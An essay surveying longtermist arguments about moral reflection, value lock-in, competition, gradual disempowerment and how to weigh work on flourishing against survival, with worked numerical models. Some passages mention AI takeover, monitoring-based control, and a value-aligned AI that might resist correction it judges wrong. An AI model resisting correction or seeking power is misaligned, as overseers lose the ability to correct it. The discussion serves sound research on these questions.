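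MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A later dictator might not need the police, because he could design citizens who sincerely loved him. The power to design people's values could also stop moral progress in a free country. Max Planck thought science advances largely because old scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality works similarly, parents who can choose their children's values might preserve the prejudices of their own time. Social pressure could have the same effect on adults, who might prove their loyalty by making themselves permanently unable to consider a view their neighbours find disgusting.

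Defenders may have a lasting advantage in space. Targets are hard to hit across light years, and a group under attack could surround itself with dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. Whoever first settles a star system might therefore keep it indefinitely. Settlement could come soon after AGI, since MacAskill estimates that launching small spacecraft to every reachable galaxy would take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

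Lock-in can begin before any of this technology exists. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He suggests that the American founders may turn out to have achieved it, if the United States builds superintelligence first and writes liberal principles into the institutions that follow. John Adams seems to have expected similar persistence, predicting that America's institutions would take thousands of years to wear out and warning that if they began badly, only an accident could put them right.

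A small group could also take the decision away from everyone else quite early. MacAskill expects AI progress to speed itself up so sharply that a country or company with a slight lead might soon be far more powerful than all the others. Judging by history, some of those who could entrench themselves would probably try. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Decent people also have reasons to entrench their values, since fascists might take over the future if it is left open.

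MacAskill thinks that events this century will remove about a third of the expected variance in the future's value, mostly through something other than extinction or AI takeover. This figure is a personal judgement, but the wash-out objection holds only if such events are extremely unlikely, which would require several independent mechanisms all to fail.

### Competition that nobody controls

A reflective process could also lose control without anyone seizing power. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future "evolutionary" if competition drives the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so there were more of them and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away,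 died or became farmers, because the groups had no way to agree on a different outcome.

Assadi thinks something similar could happen to digital minds. Employers would make the most copies of whichever minds worked hardest, and after many rounds of copying, the resulting minds might care about little besides work. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, they would no longer be conscious, because consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who spent their resources on anything except further settlement would fall behind. Suppose one group grows by 2 per cent a year, while another uses a tenth of its growth to support reflection and so grows by 1.8 per cent. If they start at the same size, the first is seven times as large after a thousand years and about fifty times as large after two thousand.

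Modern societies don't seem to live under this kind of pressure. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for example, and survive despite a policy Assadi considers both less safe and bad for their economies. He suspects this freedom is temporary. People now have much more wealth than they need to survive, and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate harmful practices. If growth and invention eventually stop while populations keep rising, both of these protections will disappear.

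He identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but give a competitive advantage, independent powers could agree to ban them, or defence could become so strong that each community could ignore its rivals. If competition would lead to an evolutionary future without any of these safeguards, the chance of that future is at least the chance that all three are missing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong agreement if there is no government, and a 40 per cent chance of no defensive advantage if there is neither. The chance that all three are missing is then 10 per cent. That chance would fall to 1 per cent if each safeguard were about 78 per cent likely even when the earlier ones had failed.

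MacAskill and Assadi argue in *Beyond Existential Risk* that future people will probably understand evolutionary forces well enough to coordinate against them. This makes the second safeguard more likely, though understanding the problem was not enough for the fishing towns. A more serious problem is that all three safeguards can also make a bad arrangement permanent. For example, a government with the power to stop an arms race everywhere can also suppress debate everywhere.

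Ideas also compete. A chain letter spreads because it tells people to copy it, whether or not its threats are true, and a creed that tells its followers to recruit others and ignore critics can spread in the same way. Persuasive AI could speed this up, since false claims worked about as well as true ones in the experiments on AI persuasion. A bad idea may do little lasting harm if it goes out of fashion, but it is much more dangerous if its followers can make it permanent first.

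### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes another way people could lose control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied.

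This could happen without any machine rebelling. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that waits for human officials falls behind its rivals. Once a state gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it might come to resemble an oil-rich autocracy, whose rulers can neglect their citizens because they don't rely on their taxes. Losses in one area would cause losses in another. Companies with very few human employees could use their wealth to change the law and shape public opinion, which would make it harder for people to reverse the changes by voting.

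In this scenario, people might have excellent AI advisers and reflect better than anyone has before, but their conclusions would no longer affect what happens.

One could object that people will own the AI systems, and that loyal systems would warn them of the danger. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens even if each system does what its owner wants, because a loyal adviser may correctly tell every company that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Another objection is that people may not need to be useful to have influence. Many democracies treat pensioners generously, though they do little paid work. But pensioners vote, and they live among workers who expect to retire one day. Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests mostly on economic reasoning and historical comparisons, since no society has yet tried to get by without human labour.

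### Hanson's objection to waiting

One way to protect against all these dangers is to prevent irreversible changes until people have finished reflecting. Hanson (2021) thinks this would be a disaster. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, he argues that small local choices are often correlated across people and over time, so within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. For example, millions of people bought cars, and the world's cities were rebuilt around them without anyone deciding that they should be, which would now be extraordinarily expensive to reverse.

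Governments need to control only a few activities to prevent a few specific disasters, such as nuclear war. But some authority would have to control nearly all activities for centuries to prevent every change that is irreversible in practice, which Hanson says would deserve the name "world government". People would grow used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, and it would become the sort of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

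*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how such a government could do more harm than good even if it worked. The government removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism, but its authoritarian controls permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5 per cent. If a free civilisation is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

A defender of the long reflection can reply that people need to rule out only changes that are irreversible in principle, and could allow those that are merely hard to reverse. But by that standard, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. If difficulty did count, somebody would have to decide how hard is too hard, and that person or body would have great power over everyone else. Defenders also point out that most of human history was very static by modern standards, so people can evidently live with little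 change. That makes a long pause more feasible, but it also makes it more plausible that the pause would never end, as Hanson fears.

Part of the disagreement is about values. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a fiercely competitive society of emulated human brains, and he has said he would prefer an unconstrained version of it to a reflection that never ended. Many people who favour the long reflection would regard that society as close to a catastrophe.

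Hanson makes a strong case against freezing the world for centuries, but a much weaker one against good reflective governance as Cotton-Barratt describes it, in which people reflect indefinitely while life goes on. People would still have to protect their reflection from competition somehow.

### Separating deliberation from competition

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposes a way to protect deliberation from competition without stopping everything else. Alice and Bob are rivals who haven't yet worked out what they want. If they spend years competing in person, they will turn into people who are good at winning, and may adopt whatever ideology is most useful or most catchy. Agreeing to stop would be hard, because they would have to give up economic growth as well as fighting. So each has an AI system compete for them by making money, gaining influence and keeping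 them safe, while they take their time to think. When they know what they want, they tell their systems how to use what the systems have gained.

The plan only works if the AI systems are aligned with their owners, since a system seeking power for itself wouldn't hand it back. The plan also can't keep competition out of deliberation completely. Alice and Bob need to talk to learn and to settle their differences, but every conversation gives each a chance to mislead or manipulate the other. If they deliberate separately, they lose each other's criticism and may no longer trust each other when they meet again. Christiano expects this to be messy and doesn't claim to have a solution.

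Two rivals may also wait too long to make a deal. While neither knows who will end up more powerful, both have a reason to promise to treat the loser well. If they talk slowly while their AI systems compete at full speed, one may win before they agree on anything. Christiano suggests they could quickly make a minimal agreement not to find out who is winning until they have negotiated a better agreement.

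In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that people may have learned to deliberate as well as they do only because of competition. Many societies now use standards of reasoning that came from the European Enlightenment, and he thinks these spread largely by conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest and keep up with richer neighbours. People also choose beliefs, like clothes, partly to impress their allies, so without outside pressure their standards might drift as fashions do. Christiano had already admitted to a similar fear. A community with terrible habits of thought normally loses out to others, but under his plan it would keep its share of the universe however badly it reasoned.

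Wei Dai thought that failures of deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10 per cent would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to harder ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the first kind and few of the second, so on his figures, removing competition would lose about 5 per cent of the future's value. That loss could be worth accepting to stop competition from shaping people's values, but on Wei Dai's view it could be far larger.

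Neither Christiano nor Wei Dai had much evidence for his view. Christiano saw little historical support for permanent backsliding, and noted that many of the societies that did go backwards did so in part because of violence and insecure property, both of which his plan is meant to remove. Wei Dai agreed that direct evidence of permanent backsliding is scarce, but thought that standards of public argument were already getting much worse. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises a related objection to both pauses and long reflections, which is that lack of time to think may not be the problem. If people don't reliably notice their mistakes, protecting them from competition gives them more time to make mistakes.

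Christiano estimated that each year of delay in settling space would lose only about a billionth of the future's value, so waiting a thousand years would lose a millionth. But he didn't expect people to wait that long. He imagined that biological humans would get ten years or more to deliberate, perhaps as much as a generation, and when a commenter pressed him, he conceded that even this might be unrealistic.

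## How to compare reflection with survival and other factors

People who could work to protect reflection could instead try to prevent pandemics, make AI safe or do many other things that might improve the long-run future. They need a common scale to choose between these. The simplest scale uses MacAskill's two factors, Surviving and Flourishing, but reflection is only part of Flourishing, and it isn't obvious how large a part.

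### Surviving times Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives the model by simplifying the future's expected value. It considers only what happens after 2100. Surviving means reaching 2100 without anything having guaranteed a future of almost no value, which is one within 0.1 percentage points of zero if the best feasible future scores 100. Futures in which humanity fails to survive then add next to nothing to the total. Humanity also has to get through later centuries, but Forethought assumes that nobody today can change the chance of that. This chance multiplies the value of every option equally, so it makes no difference to the comparison. That leaves

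V = S × F,

where S is the chance of surviving this century and F is the expected value of the future if we do.

In the earlier example, with S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, perfect flourishing adds 72 points to V and perfect survival adds 2, a ratio of 36. In general, this ratio is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

The ratio depends heavily on the estimates of S and F. Forethought's range of reasonable estimates gives ratios from 1.9 (S at 65 per cent, F at 50 per cent) to 9,801 (S at 99 per cent, F at 1 per cent). Its best guess is around 100.

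The difference is smaller if we compare one percentage point of each. With S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, an extra point on F adds 0.8 points to V and an extra point on S adds 0.1, a ratio of 8. The ratio for the whole problem is higher because F has 90 points left to gain and S has only 20. A point on F is worth more whenever S is greater than F. Even if the chance of catastrophe were 85 per cent, which would put S at 15 per cent, a point on F would be worth 1.5 times as much as a point on S.

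Forethought adds that the possibility of aliens makes F lower than it first appears, because settlers from Earth might displace aliens who would have used some of the same resources equally well. That part of the value would have existed without us. Suppose the expected future is worth 10, the best feasible one is worth 100, aliens would otherwise use half of the resources that humanity could reach, and the two civilisations would split those resources evenly when they met. Forethought's formula then subtracts 2.5 from both figures, and F falls from 10 per cent to about 7.7 per cent.

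All these ratios measure the size of a problem but not how much a given effort would achieve, because they leave out how hard each factor is to change.

### Where reflection fits into Flourishing

Forethought doesn't separate reflection from everything else in Flourishing, but a small extension of its model can illustrate how to do it, with made-up figures. Let R be the chance that a good reflective process steers the future if humanity survives. Let G be the average value of surviving futures with such a process, and L their average value without one. Then

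V = S × [R × G + (1 − R) × L].

Raising R by one percentage point adds S × (G − L) points to V, and raising S by one percentage point adds R × G + (1 − R) × L points. The table uses assumed values of 0.8 for S and 1/6 for R.

| Case | G | L | A point on R adds | A point on S adds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection is decisive | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.384 | 0.100 | 3.8 |
| Reflection rarely finds the right values | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.37 |
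| The future goes well anyway | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.080 | 0.417 | 0.19 |

If reflection is decisive, F is 10 per cent, as in MacAskill's example, and a point on R is worth nearly four times as much as a point on S. If reflection rarely finds the right values, a point on R is worth only about a third as much. The future might also go well without good reflection, perhaps because an easygoing moral view is correct or because trade satisfies most views. Better reflection would still add a good deal in that case, but survival would add about five times as much, because almost any surviving future would be good.

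A point on R and a point on S are worth the same when

S(G − L) = RG + (1 − R)L,

which rearranges to

G/L = (1 + S − R) / (S − R).

With S at 0.8 and R at one in six, a point on R is worth more than a point on S only if a good process makes surviving futures more than about 2.6 times as good as they would otherwise be. If S were 0.3, it would have to make them more than 8.5 times as good, since reflection does nothing for a civilisation that dies out. If R were as high as S, no value of G would be high enough, because most of the futures that survival work saves would already have a good process.

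The comparison can change if we consider solving each problem completely. If reflection rarely finds the right values, guaranteeing a good process would add about 0.67 points to V, compared with 0.43 for guaranteeing survival, because R has much more room to rise. If reflection is decisive, guaranteeing a good process would add 32 points, less than half of the 72 points that perfect flourishing would add. The rest would have to come from something else.

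The model doesn't include how much work each point takes. Even if reflection is decisive, working on survival is the better choice when raising R by a point takes five times as much work as raising S by a point.

An average can also hide very bad futures. Suppose G is 0.5, but L is −0.1 because futures without good reflection often contain vast suffering. If R is one in six, the good and bad futures cancel out exactly. Raising S by a point then adds nothing, while raising R by a point adds 0.48. If L were any lower, raising S would lower the expected value. Forethought avoids this difficulty by assuming F is positive.

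The model also treats S and R as independent, which they probably aren't. Forethought gives an example of how survival and the future's quality could be connected. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, F is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent. If someone then prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95 per cent chance that they live in the badly run world. The future they saved has an expected value of only 1.9 per cent, so their work did about a fifth as much good as the 10 per cent average suggests.

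Forethought also gives an argument for valuing survival work more highly. If powerful AI needs very little computing power, an AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids one could produce more value from the same machines. Forethought thinks this argument is weaker, though it accepts that this is debatable.

Better reflection might help people avoid catastrophes too, including those in later centuries. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, shows how much later risks matter. If the risk of extinction is r in every century, humanity can expect to survive for another

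(1 − r) / r

centuries. With a risk of 20 per cent, that is four centuries, and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth falls to about four billion. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century to the four. A reflective process that halved the risk in every century would add five.

Thorstad doubts that people today can do much about risks in the distant future. A reflective process might be an exception, but only if it lasts.

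### Whether a good process would have come anyway

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to include both how long a change lasts and whether it would have happened without us. They consider some feature of the world, such as a good reflective process, and an event that helps to bring it about. Let T be the total time the feature lasts given the event, ΔT the extra time it lasts because of the event, and ΔV the extra value. Then

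significance = ΔV/ΔT, persistence = T, and contingency = ΔT/T.

Multiplying the three gives ΔV, the difference the event makes.

Suppose a campaign sets up a good process that lasts a million years and makes each year better by one unit. If nobody else would ever have set one up, contingency is 1 and the campaign adds a million units. If other people would have set up the same process a thousand years later, contingency is 0.001 and the campaign adds only a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that a bad system becomes permanent during those thousand years. The campaign then adds about 100,900 units in expectation. So even if humanity would probably develop good reflection in the end, a small risk of lock-in can make developing it sooner very valuable.

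The framework is easy to misuse when the factors are uncertain. Suppose a reform is equally likely to help create a process that lasts a million years but would have existed anyway, or one that lasts only a century but would not have existed otherwise. If each year of a good process is again worth one unit, the reform adds either nothing or 100 units, so its expected value is 50. Someone who multiplied the average persistence by the average contingency would get about 250,000. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by working out the change in expected duration first. The mistake is tempting when assessing reflection because the processes that people have the strongest reasons to set up anyway may also be the ones that last.

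### Four ways to change a trajectory

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord pictures history as a curve showing the value at each moment. The value of the future is the area under the curve, and the value of changing the future's course is the area between the old curve and the new one. He names four simple kinds of change.

If a civilisation lasts 1,000 years, and each of the first 100 years is worth 1 unit and each of the remaining 900 is worth 10, its total value is 9,100 units.

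| Kind of change | Example | Value added |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Everything happens a year earlier, with the same end date | 9 |
| Speed-up | Change becomes twice as fast, so the poor century takes 50 years | 450 |
| Gain | Every year becomes 0.1 units better | 100 |
| Enhancement | Every year becomes 1 per cent better | 91 |

Lowering the risk of immediate extinction by one percentage point would also add 91 units. If the good period lasted a million years instead of 900, the gain, the enhancement and the lower risk would each add about 100,000 units. The advancement would still add 9 and the speed-up 450.

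Work on reflection could fall into any of these four categories. If humanity is sure to develop a good process eventually, helping it do so a year sooner is an advancement, whose value doesn't grow with the length of the future. A society that learned from its mistakes faster would produce a speed-up. If reflection ended one harmful practice that would otherwise have continued forever, that would be a gain. If it changed how a civilisation used all its resources, that would be an enhancement, which becomes more valuable as the civilisation grows larger and richer. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* mentions two ways that early actions might have such lasting effects. Values may become locked in, or a society with several possible stable states may settle into one early on.

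An advancement could also do harm. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* considers the possibility that some future invention will inevitably cause extinction soon after its discovery. Bringing all progress forward by a year would then bring extinction forward by a year too. In the example, the civilisation would lose one poor year and gain no good ones, a net loss of 1 unit. This is a reason to want wisdom to advance faster than technology, instead of speeding up both together.

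### The argument against Maxipok

Someone who follows Maxipok tries only to raise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi say this would make sense if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one almost worthless and the other extremely good, and no action could lead to a future outside them. Under this assumption, which they call Dichotomy, improving a future within its cluster achieves very little, so the best actions do nearly all their good by making the good cluster more likely.

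The two philosophers look for reasons to believe this. One possibility is that any civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the possible value would eventually achieve 90 per cent. They reply that the dictator in their example might never learn what is good, or might not care.

Value might instead have a low ceiling, which most surviving futures get close to. MacAskill and Assadi reply that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Suppose a happy civilisation in one solar system is already near the ceiling, and people could fill about 10²² star systems with misery. Humanity's survival could then be bad in expectation if the chance that they would do so were more than about one in 10²². Someone who accepted this view would have a reason to oppose survival, so the view can't support Maxipok.

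The last argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A civilisation would then achieve either nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on whether it found that use. The evidence is mixed, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic. Perceptions of light, sound and weight grow much more slowly than the stimulus, and pleasure may too, which would count against the argument. Most people whom MacAskill and Assadi asked informally would also refuse a coin flip between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. But these people may refuse because they fear death or cannot imagine such a life. There was also no evolutionary pressure to make human pleasure as intense as pleasure can be.

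Even if the best use is that much better, different groups may divide the universe. If one group puts 10 per cent of the galaxies to the best use and the others waste the rest, the future is worth about 10 per cent of what it could be. Raising the first group's share to 11 per cent would make the future a tenth more valuable without preventing any catastrophe. This argument is less convincing if there are very many groups. If each of 10,000 groups independently has a 10 per cent chance of finding the best use, the future will almost certainly be worth between 9 and 11 per cent of what was possible. Surviving futures would then all be worth about the same, as Dichotomy requires. However, better reflection could raise every group's chance at once.

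MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should average over both possibilities, and that the average will normally include plenty of futures of middling value. One could let the dichotomous view dominate the average if its best futures are far better, but the same reasoning would give even more weight to views on which the best use of resources is a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than the rest, and there is no obvious place to stop.

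In an online comment replying to the argument, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so it can only be more or less useful than other rules, not true or false. MacAskill and Assadi had argued against a much stronger claim, that nearly everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should be guided by Maxipok. He was not sure that Bostrom had ever believed the strong form of Dichotomy needed to defend that claim. He also thought that anyone who wants people to give up a rule should show that another rule would work better in practice, not just that better actions sometimes exist.

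His criticism is fair, and Maxipok has one practical advantage over the alternatives. Rival governments can agree to avoid destroying the world without first agreeing on which values or institutions should become permanent. But following a rule that ignores K, the value of the future if we survive, will lead to bad decisions whenever protecting humanity makes its future much worse, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a strong world government.

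Cotton-Barratt roughly accepts Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most harmful lock-ins would destroy over nine-tenths of civilisation's potential value. If so, they already count as existential catastrophes, and someone following Maxipok has a reason to work on reflection. In *Beyond Maxipok*, he doubts that lasting changes other than survival and good reflective governance should be high priorities, because most of them would make later reflection harder. MacAskill and Assadi recommend a wider range of work, covering any event around which people's decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1 per cent, such as the choice of rules for space or the rights of digital beings.

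### The tractability objection

Forethought gives several reasons why Flourishing may be less tractable than Surviving, and they apply to reflection as well.

People already want to survive. The US government values a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to remove a 0.1 per cent risk of everyone in the country dying. Campaigners against such risks mainly have to convince people that the danger is real. Far fewer people care strongly whether their descendants will reflect well on what to do with distant galaxies, and some people will oppose changes that hurt their own interests, such as giving AI systems rights.

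Individual companies, foundations and governments can also do more on their own to improve the chance of survival than to improve reflection. They can stockpile masks, develop lamps that kill viruses or pay for research on AI alignment, but a better system of collective decision-making needs many other people's agreement.

Work on reflection may also come too early or too late. If a problem arises only after AI becomes superintelligent, the AI systems of that time may make today's work irrelevant. A new field also takes years to produce results, and superintelligence may arrive first. Forethought thinks some projects are still very valuable after a 90 per cent discount for these risks.

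Forethought is optimistic partly because it concludes that problems which seem at all tractable usually differ in tractability by less than a factor of about a hundred. Suppose each doubling of the effort on a typical problem solves another tenth of it. Solving a tenth of a problem ten times less tractable would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the effort. A problem ten times more tractable would be solved after a single doubling, and few large, neglected problems can be that easy. Forethought also points out that ten years earlier, work on AI takeover looked nearly hopeless, even to Forethought's own writers. Research and new organisations then gave people useful things to do, and the same could happen with reflection.

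Forethought guesses that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than Surviving and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these roughly cancel out. Combined with its guess that the problem is 100 times larger, this would make extra work on Flourishing 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as extra work on Surviving. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable, with Flourishing possibly more valuable. This is much more cautious than its figures, but reasonable because the least certain figure could be badly wrong.

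Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually do the easiest things. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on survival and $10 million on reflection, and each doubling of spending buys a fixed amount of progress, which may differ between the two. An extra million dollars then covers about 95 times as much of a doubling for reflection as for survival. If reflection is decisive, so that a point on R is worth 3.8 times a point on S, the extra million should go to reflection unless doubling spending on reflection buys less than about 1/370 as many points as doubling spending on survival.

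This test assumes that returns diminish in this particular way, so it may be harder to pass than it looks. MacAskill and colleagues note that neglectedness is a reason to work on a problem only if returns diminish. A small field might achieve almost nothing until it has found a workable approach. Nobody has measured how much any amount of spending raises R, and in experiments, most effects of deliberation either faded or are known to have lasted only until the final follow-up. For now, a modest amount of research into what might work is much easier to justify than a large programme that assumes a particular approach works.

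### Cluelessness about distant effects

Even a project with clear benefits today might do more harm than good over a million years. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the difficulty of knowing which it will do. In a 2016 paper, Hilary Greaves separates harmless cases from troubling ones. Helping a stranger across the road may slightly change the traffic, which may change who is born, but we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant than a future saint, so we can reasonably treat these possibilities as cancelling out. In the troubling cases, we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no idea how to weigh them.

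Work meant to improve reflection could also make it worse. Teaching people to argue better about ethics might help them find their mistakes, or it might give fanatics better arguments. Bringing rival groups together might lead to compromise, or it might make each group hurry to secure its position before the others change the rules. A project with a 51 per cent chance of raising R by one point and a 49 per cent chance of lowering it by one raises R by 0.02 points in expectation. If the chances are reversed, it lowers R by the same amount. Nobody can judge the next thousand years well enough to tell these two cases apart.

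Survival work has this problem too. Better masks fairly clearly reduce deaths in a pandemic, but whether humanity's survival is good in the long run depends on F, which nobody knows very well. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In a model Thorstad examines, whether a million dollars is better spent on preventing extinction or on global health depends on how fast humanity spreads through space. If humanity eventually spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, preventing extinction is the better choice as long as the risk of extinction stays below about 1.34 per cent a century. If settlers instead pause for a thousand years at each star, the risk has to stay below about 0.145 per cent. With those pauses and a risk of 1.34 per cent, spending on global health would be about five hundred times as valuable.

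Cotton-Barratt's idea of basins of attraction offers a partial answer. People who set up good reflection don't need to predict which moral questions will arise, because those who come later can deal with them. This makes reflection less vulnerable to cluelessness than a plan to lock in particular values. But it only helps once a good process exists, and anyone trying to create one still has to judge which present actions make it more likely. A general increase in honesty and cooperation seems fairly likely to help, while the effect of founding a powerful new institution to oversee humanity's reflection is much harder to judge.

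### Weighting scenarios by their stakes

People who are unsure how much reflection achieves should average G and L across the possibilities before comparing R with S, rather than average the ratios in the table above. If there is a 10 per cent chance that reflection is decisive and a 90 per cent chance that it rarely finds the right values, the expected value of G is 0.077, while L is 0.02 either way. A point on R then adds 0.046 points to V and a point on S adds 0.030. The point on R is worth about one and a half times as much, even though reflection will probably achieve little, because so much more value depends on reflection in the unlikely case where it is decisive.

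But a lot is at stake in other cases too. If the three cases in the table are equally likely, raising R by a point is worth about 0.88 times as much as raising S by a point. Much of the value then comes from futures that go well even without good reflection, and these depend more on survival.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use similar reasoning about the three scenarios for moral convergence. If almost nobody's values would converge on anyone else's, you might conclude that the best way to improve the future is to get as much power as possible. In an example from Forethought's essay, you have a billionth of the world's power, and the future is on course to achieve a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you had all the power. If you increase your share a hundredfold over a lifetime of seeking power, the future achieves a millionth of that value, so you have added about one part in a million.

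Now suppose that humans, AI systems and aliens would broadly converge under good conditions, and that S is 80 per cent and F is 10 per cent. You can add one part in a million by raising S by a thousandth of a percentage point, or F by about an eighth of that. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person who devotes their life to the problem can do better, so they recommend acting mostly as though broad convergence were true. If you think broad convergence is only a ninth as likely as almost no convergence, you would need to raise S by nine thousandths of a percentage point to do as much expected good as by seeking power. That may still be possible.

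MacAskill has another reason, which the essay describes as much more debatable. He thinks that if there were almost no convergence, his own values after reflection would probably be closer to common sense, and he would care less about what happens to distant galaxies.

The calculation's conclusion holds for people with ordinary prospects, but not for someone who might gain a great deal of power. A person who could realistically come to control 1 per cent of all power would add about 0.01 in the scenario with almost no convergence, ten thousand times as much as in the example. To match that under broad convergence, they would have to raise S by ten percentage points. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this exception, and say there may be other arguments against seeking power. Those arguments matter most for the few people who could realistically gain that much, because for them the calculation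 is no argument against seeking it.

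## What the answer implies for alignment, governance and trajectory work

Few people can realistically expect to control 1 per cent of all power, but many more could choose between research on AI alignment, a job in government and building software that helps people think. The best choice for the long-run future depends partly on what reflection can achieve.

The table ranks five kinds of work under five answers to that question. In each row, 1 marks the work that would add the most value if all five were equally difficult and neglected. AI alignment covers making AI systems do what people intend and giving them good aims. Bargaining institutions include enforceable contracts, treaties and laws against destructive threats. The ranks are judgements based on the arguments in earlier sections, and neighbouring ranks are often close.

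| If | AI alignment | Preventing seizures of power | Slowing AI | Bargaining institutions | Tools for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection converges broadly and lasts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Only humans converge with each other | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Nobody converges, but trade works | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Competition overrides reflection | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Most surviving futures are good anyway | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

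If humans and AI systems would reach the same values under good conditions, the most important thing is that whoever is in charge reflects well. Tools for reasoning then become the top priority. Alignment remains a high priority, but teaching AI systems to reflect becomes more valuable and keeping them obedient becomes less so. Preventing seizures of power matters mainly because a dictator has nobody to correct him. Slowing AI helps if a good reflective process wouldn't otherwise be ready in time. Bargaining is less necessary among people who will eventually agree.

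If only humans converge, an AI that took over would lead civilisation to values that hardly any human would reach, however carefully the AI reflected. Keeping AI under human control is then the most important task, and slowing AI development gives people more time to learn how. A human dictator is less dangerous than he would be if nobody converged, since he might eventually reach the same conclusions as everyone else.

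Much of this reverses if people can trade but don't converge on the right values. A minority with the right values then needs some power to bargain with and rules that protect its bargains. Under a single ruler, human or machine, it would have nobody to trade with, so alignment still matters a good deal. Tools for reasoning become a lower priority because only a few people need to find the right values. Slowing AI comes last, although it would give the minority longer to buy distant galaxies while most people are still poor enough to sell them at a low price.

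If competition overrides reflection, people need enforceable agreements and time to make them, because better reasoning helps little when their conclusions no longer affect what happens. Preventing seizures of power has a possible drawback here, since a single authority could end destructive competition, although it could just as easily end debate. Christiano's plan, in which AI systems compete on their owners' behalf, requires alignment, but aligned systems would not by themselves stop companies from racing one another.

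If most futures in which humanity survives are good anyway, the best work is whatever makes survival more likely. That includes alignment, slowing AI if that lowers the risk of catastrophe, and work not listed in the table, such as pandemic defences. Better reasoning would help mainly by preventing disasters.

Alignment never ranks below third, so it is a fairly safe choice for someone unsure which row is true. But people who believe different rows would want to build different systems.

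### What to align AI systems with

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), another of MacAskill's essays, describes three main approaches to AI safety. Control uses safeguards, such as other AI systems that watch for suspicious actions, to stop a system from doing harm even if it tries. Corrigibility means that the system lets people correct it or shut it down. Value alignment means that the system has good aims of its own. These approaches can support one another, but they can also conflict, because a system that cares about doing right might resist a correction it judged wrong.

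Cotton-Barratt's *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* compares two targets for AI systems. They could help people reflect and cooperate, leaving the decisions to people, or they could work out what is good and aim at it themselves.

To help people reflect, he would prioritize AI that can negotiate. A system would learn what someone wants and bargain for them, perhaps over small matters at first. He would also like AI to identify wise actions and make progress in philosophy. He wants some systems to be truthful enough to act as witnesses. For example, two rival companies could let such a system inspect their records and confirm that both were keeping an agreement, without revealing anything else. He gives personal assistants the lowest priority because he expects companies to build them anyway.

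Cotton-Barratt would also like people to hand over decisions gradually. He expects AI to make large organisations and countries act more coherently, either because one system runs them or because many people become better at acting together, which seems safer to him. Even if eight billion people can't strike a bargain, he would prefer a solution coordinated among 100,000 people to one coordinated among 100. They might still choose to hand power to a single AI, but only after reflecting.

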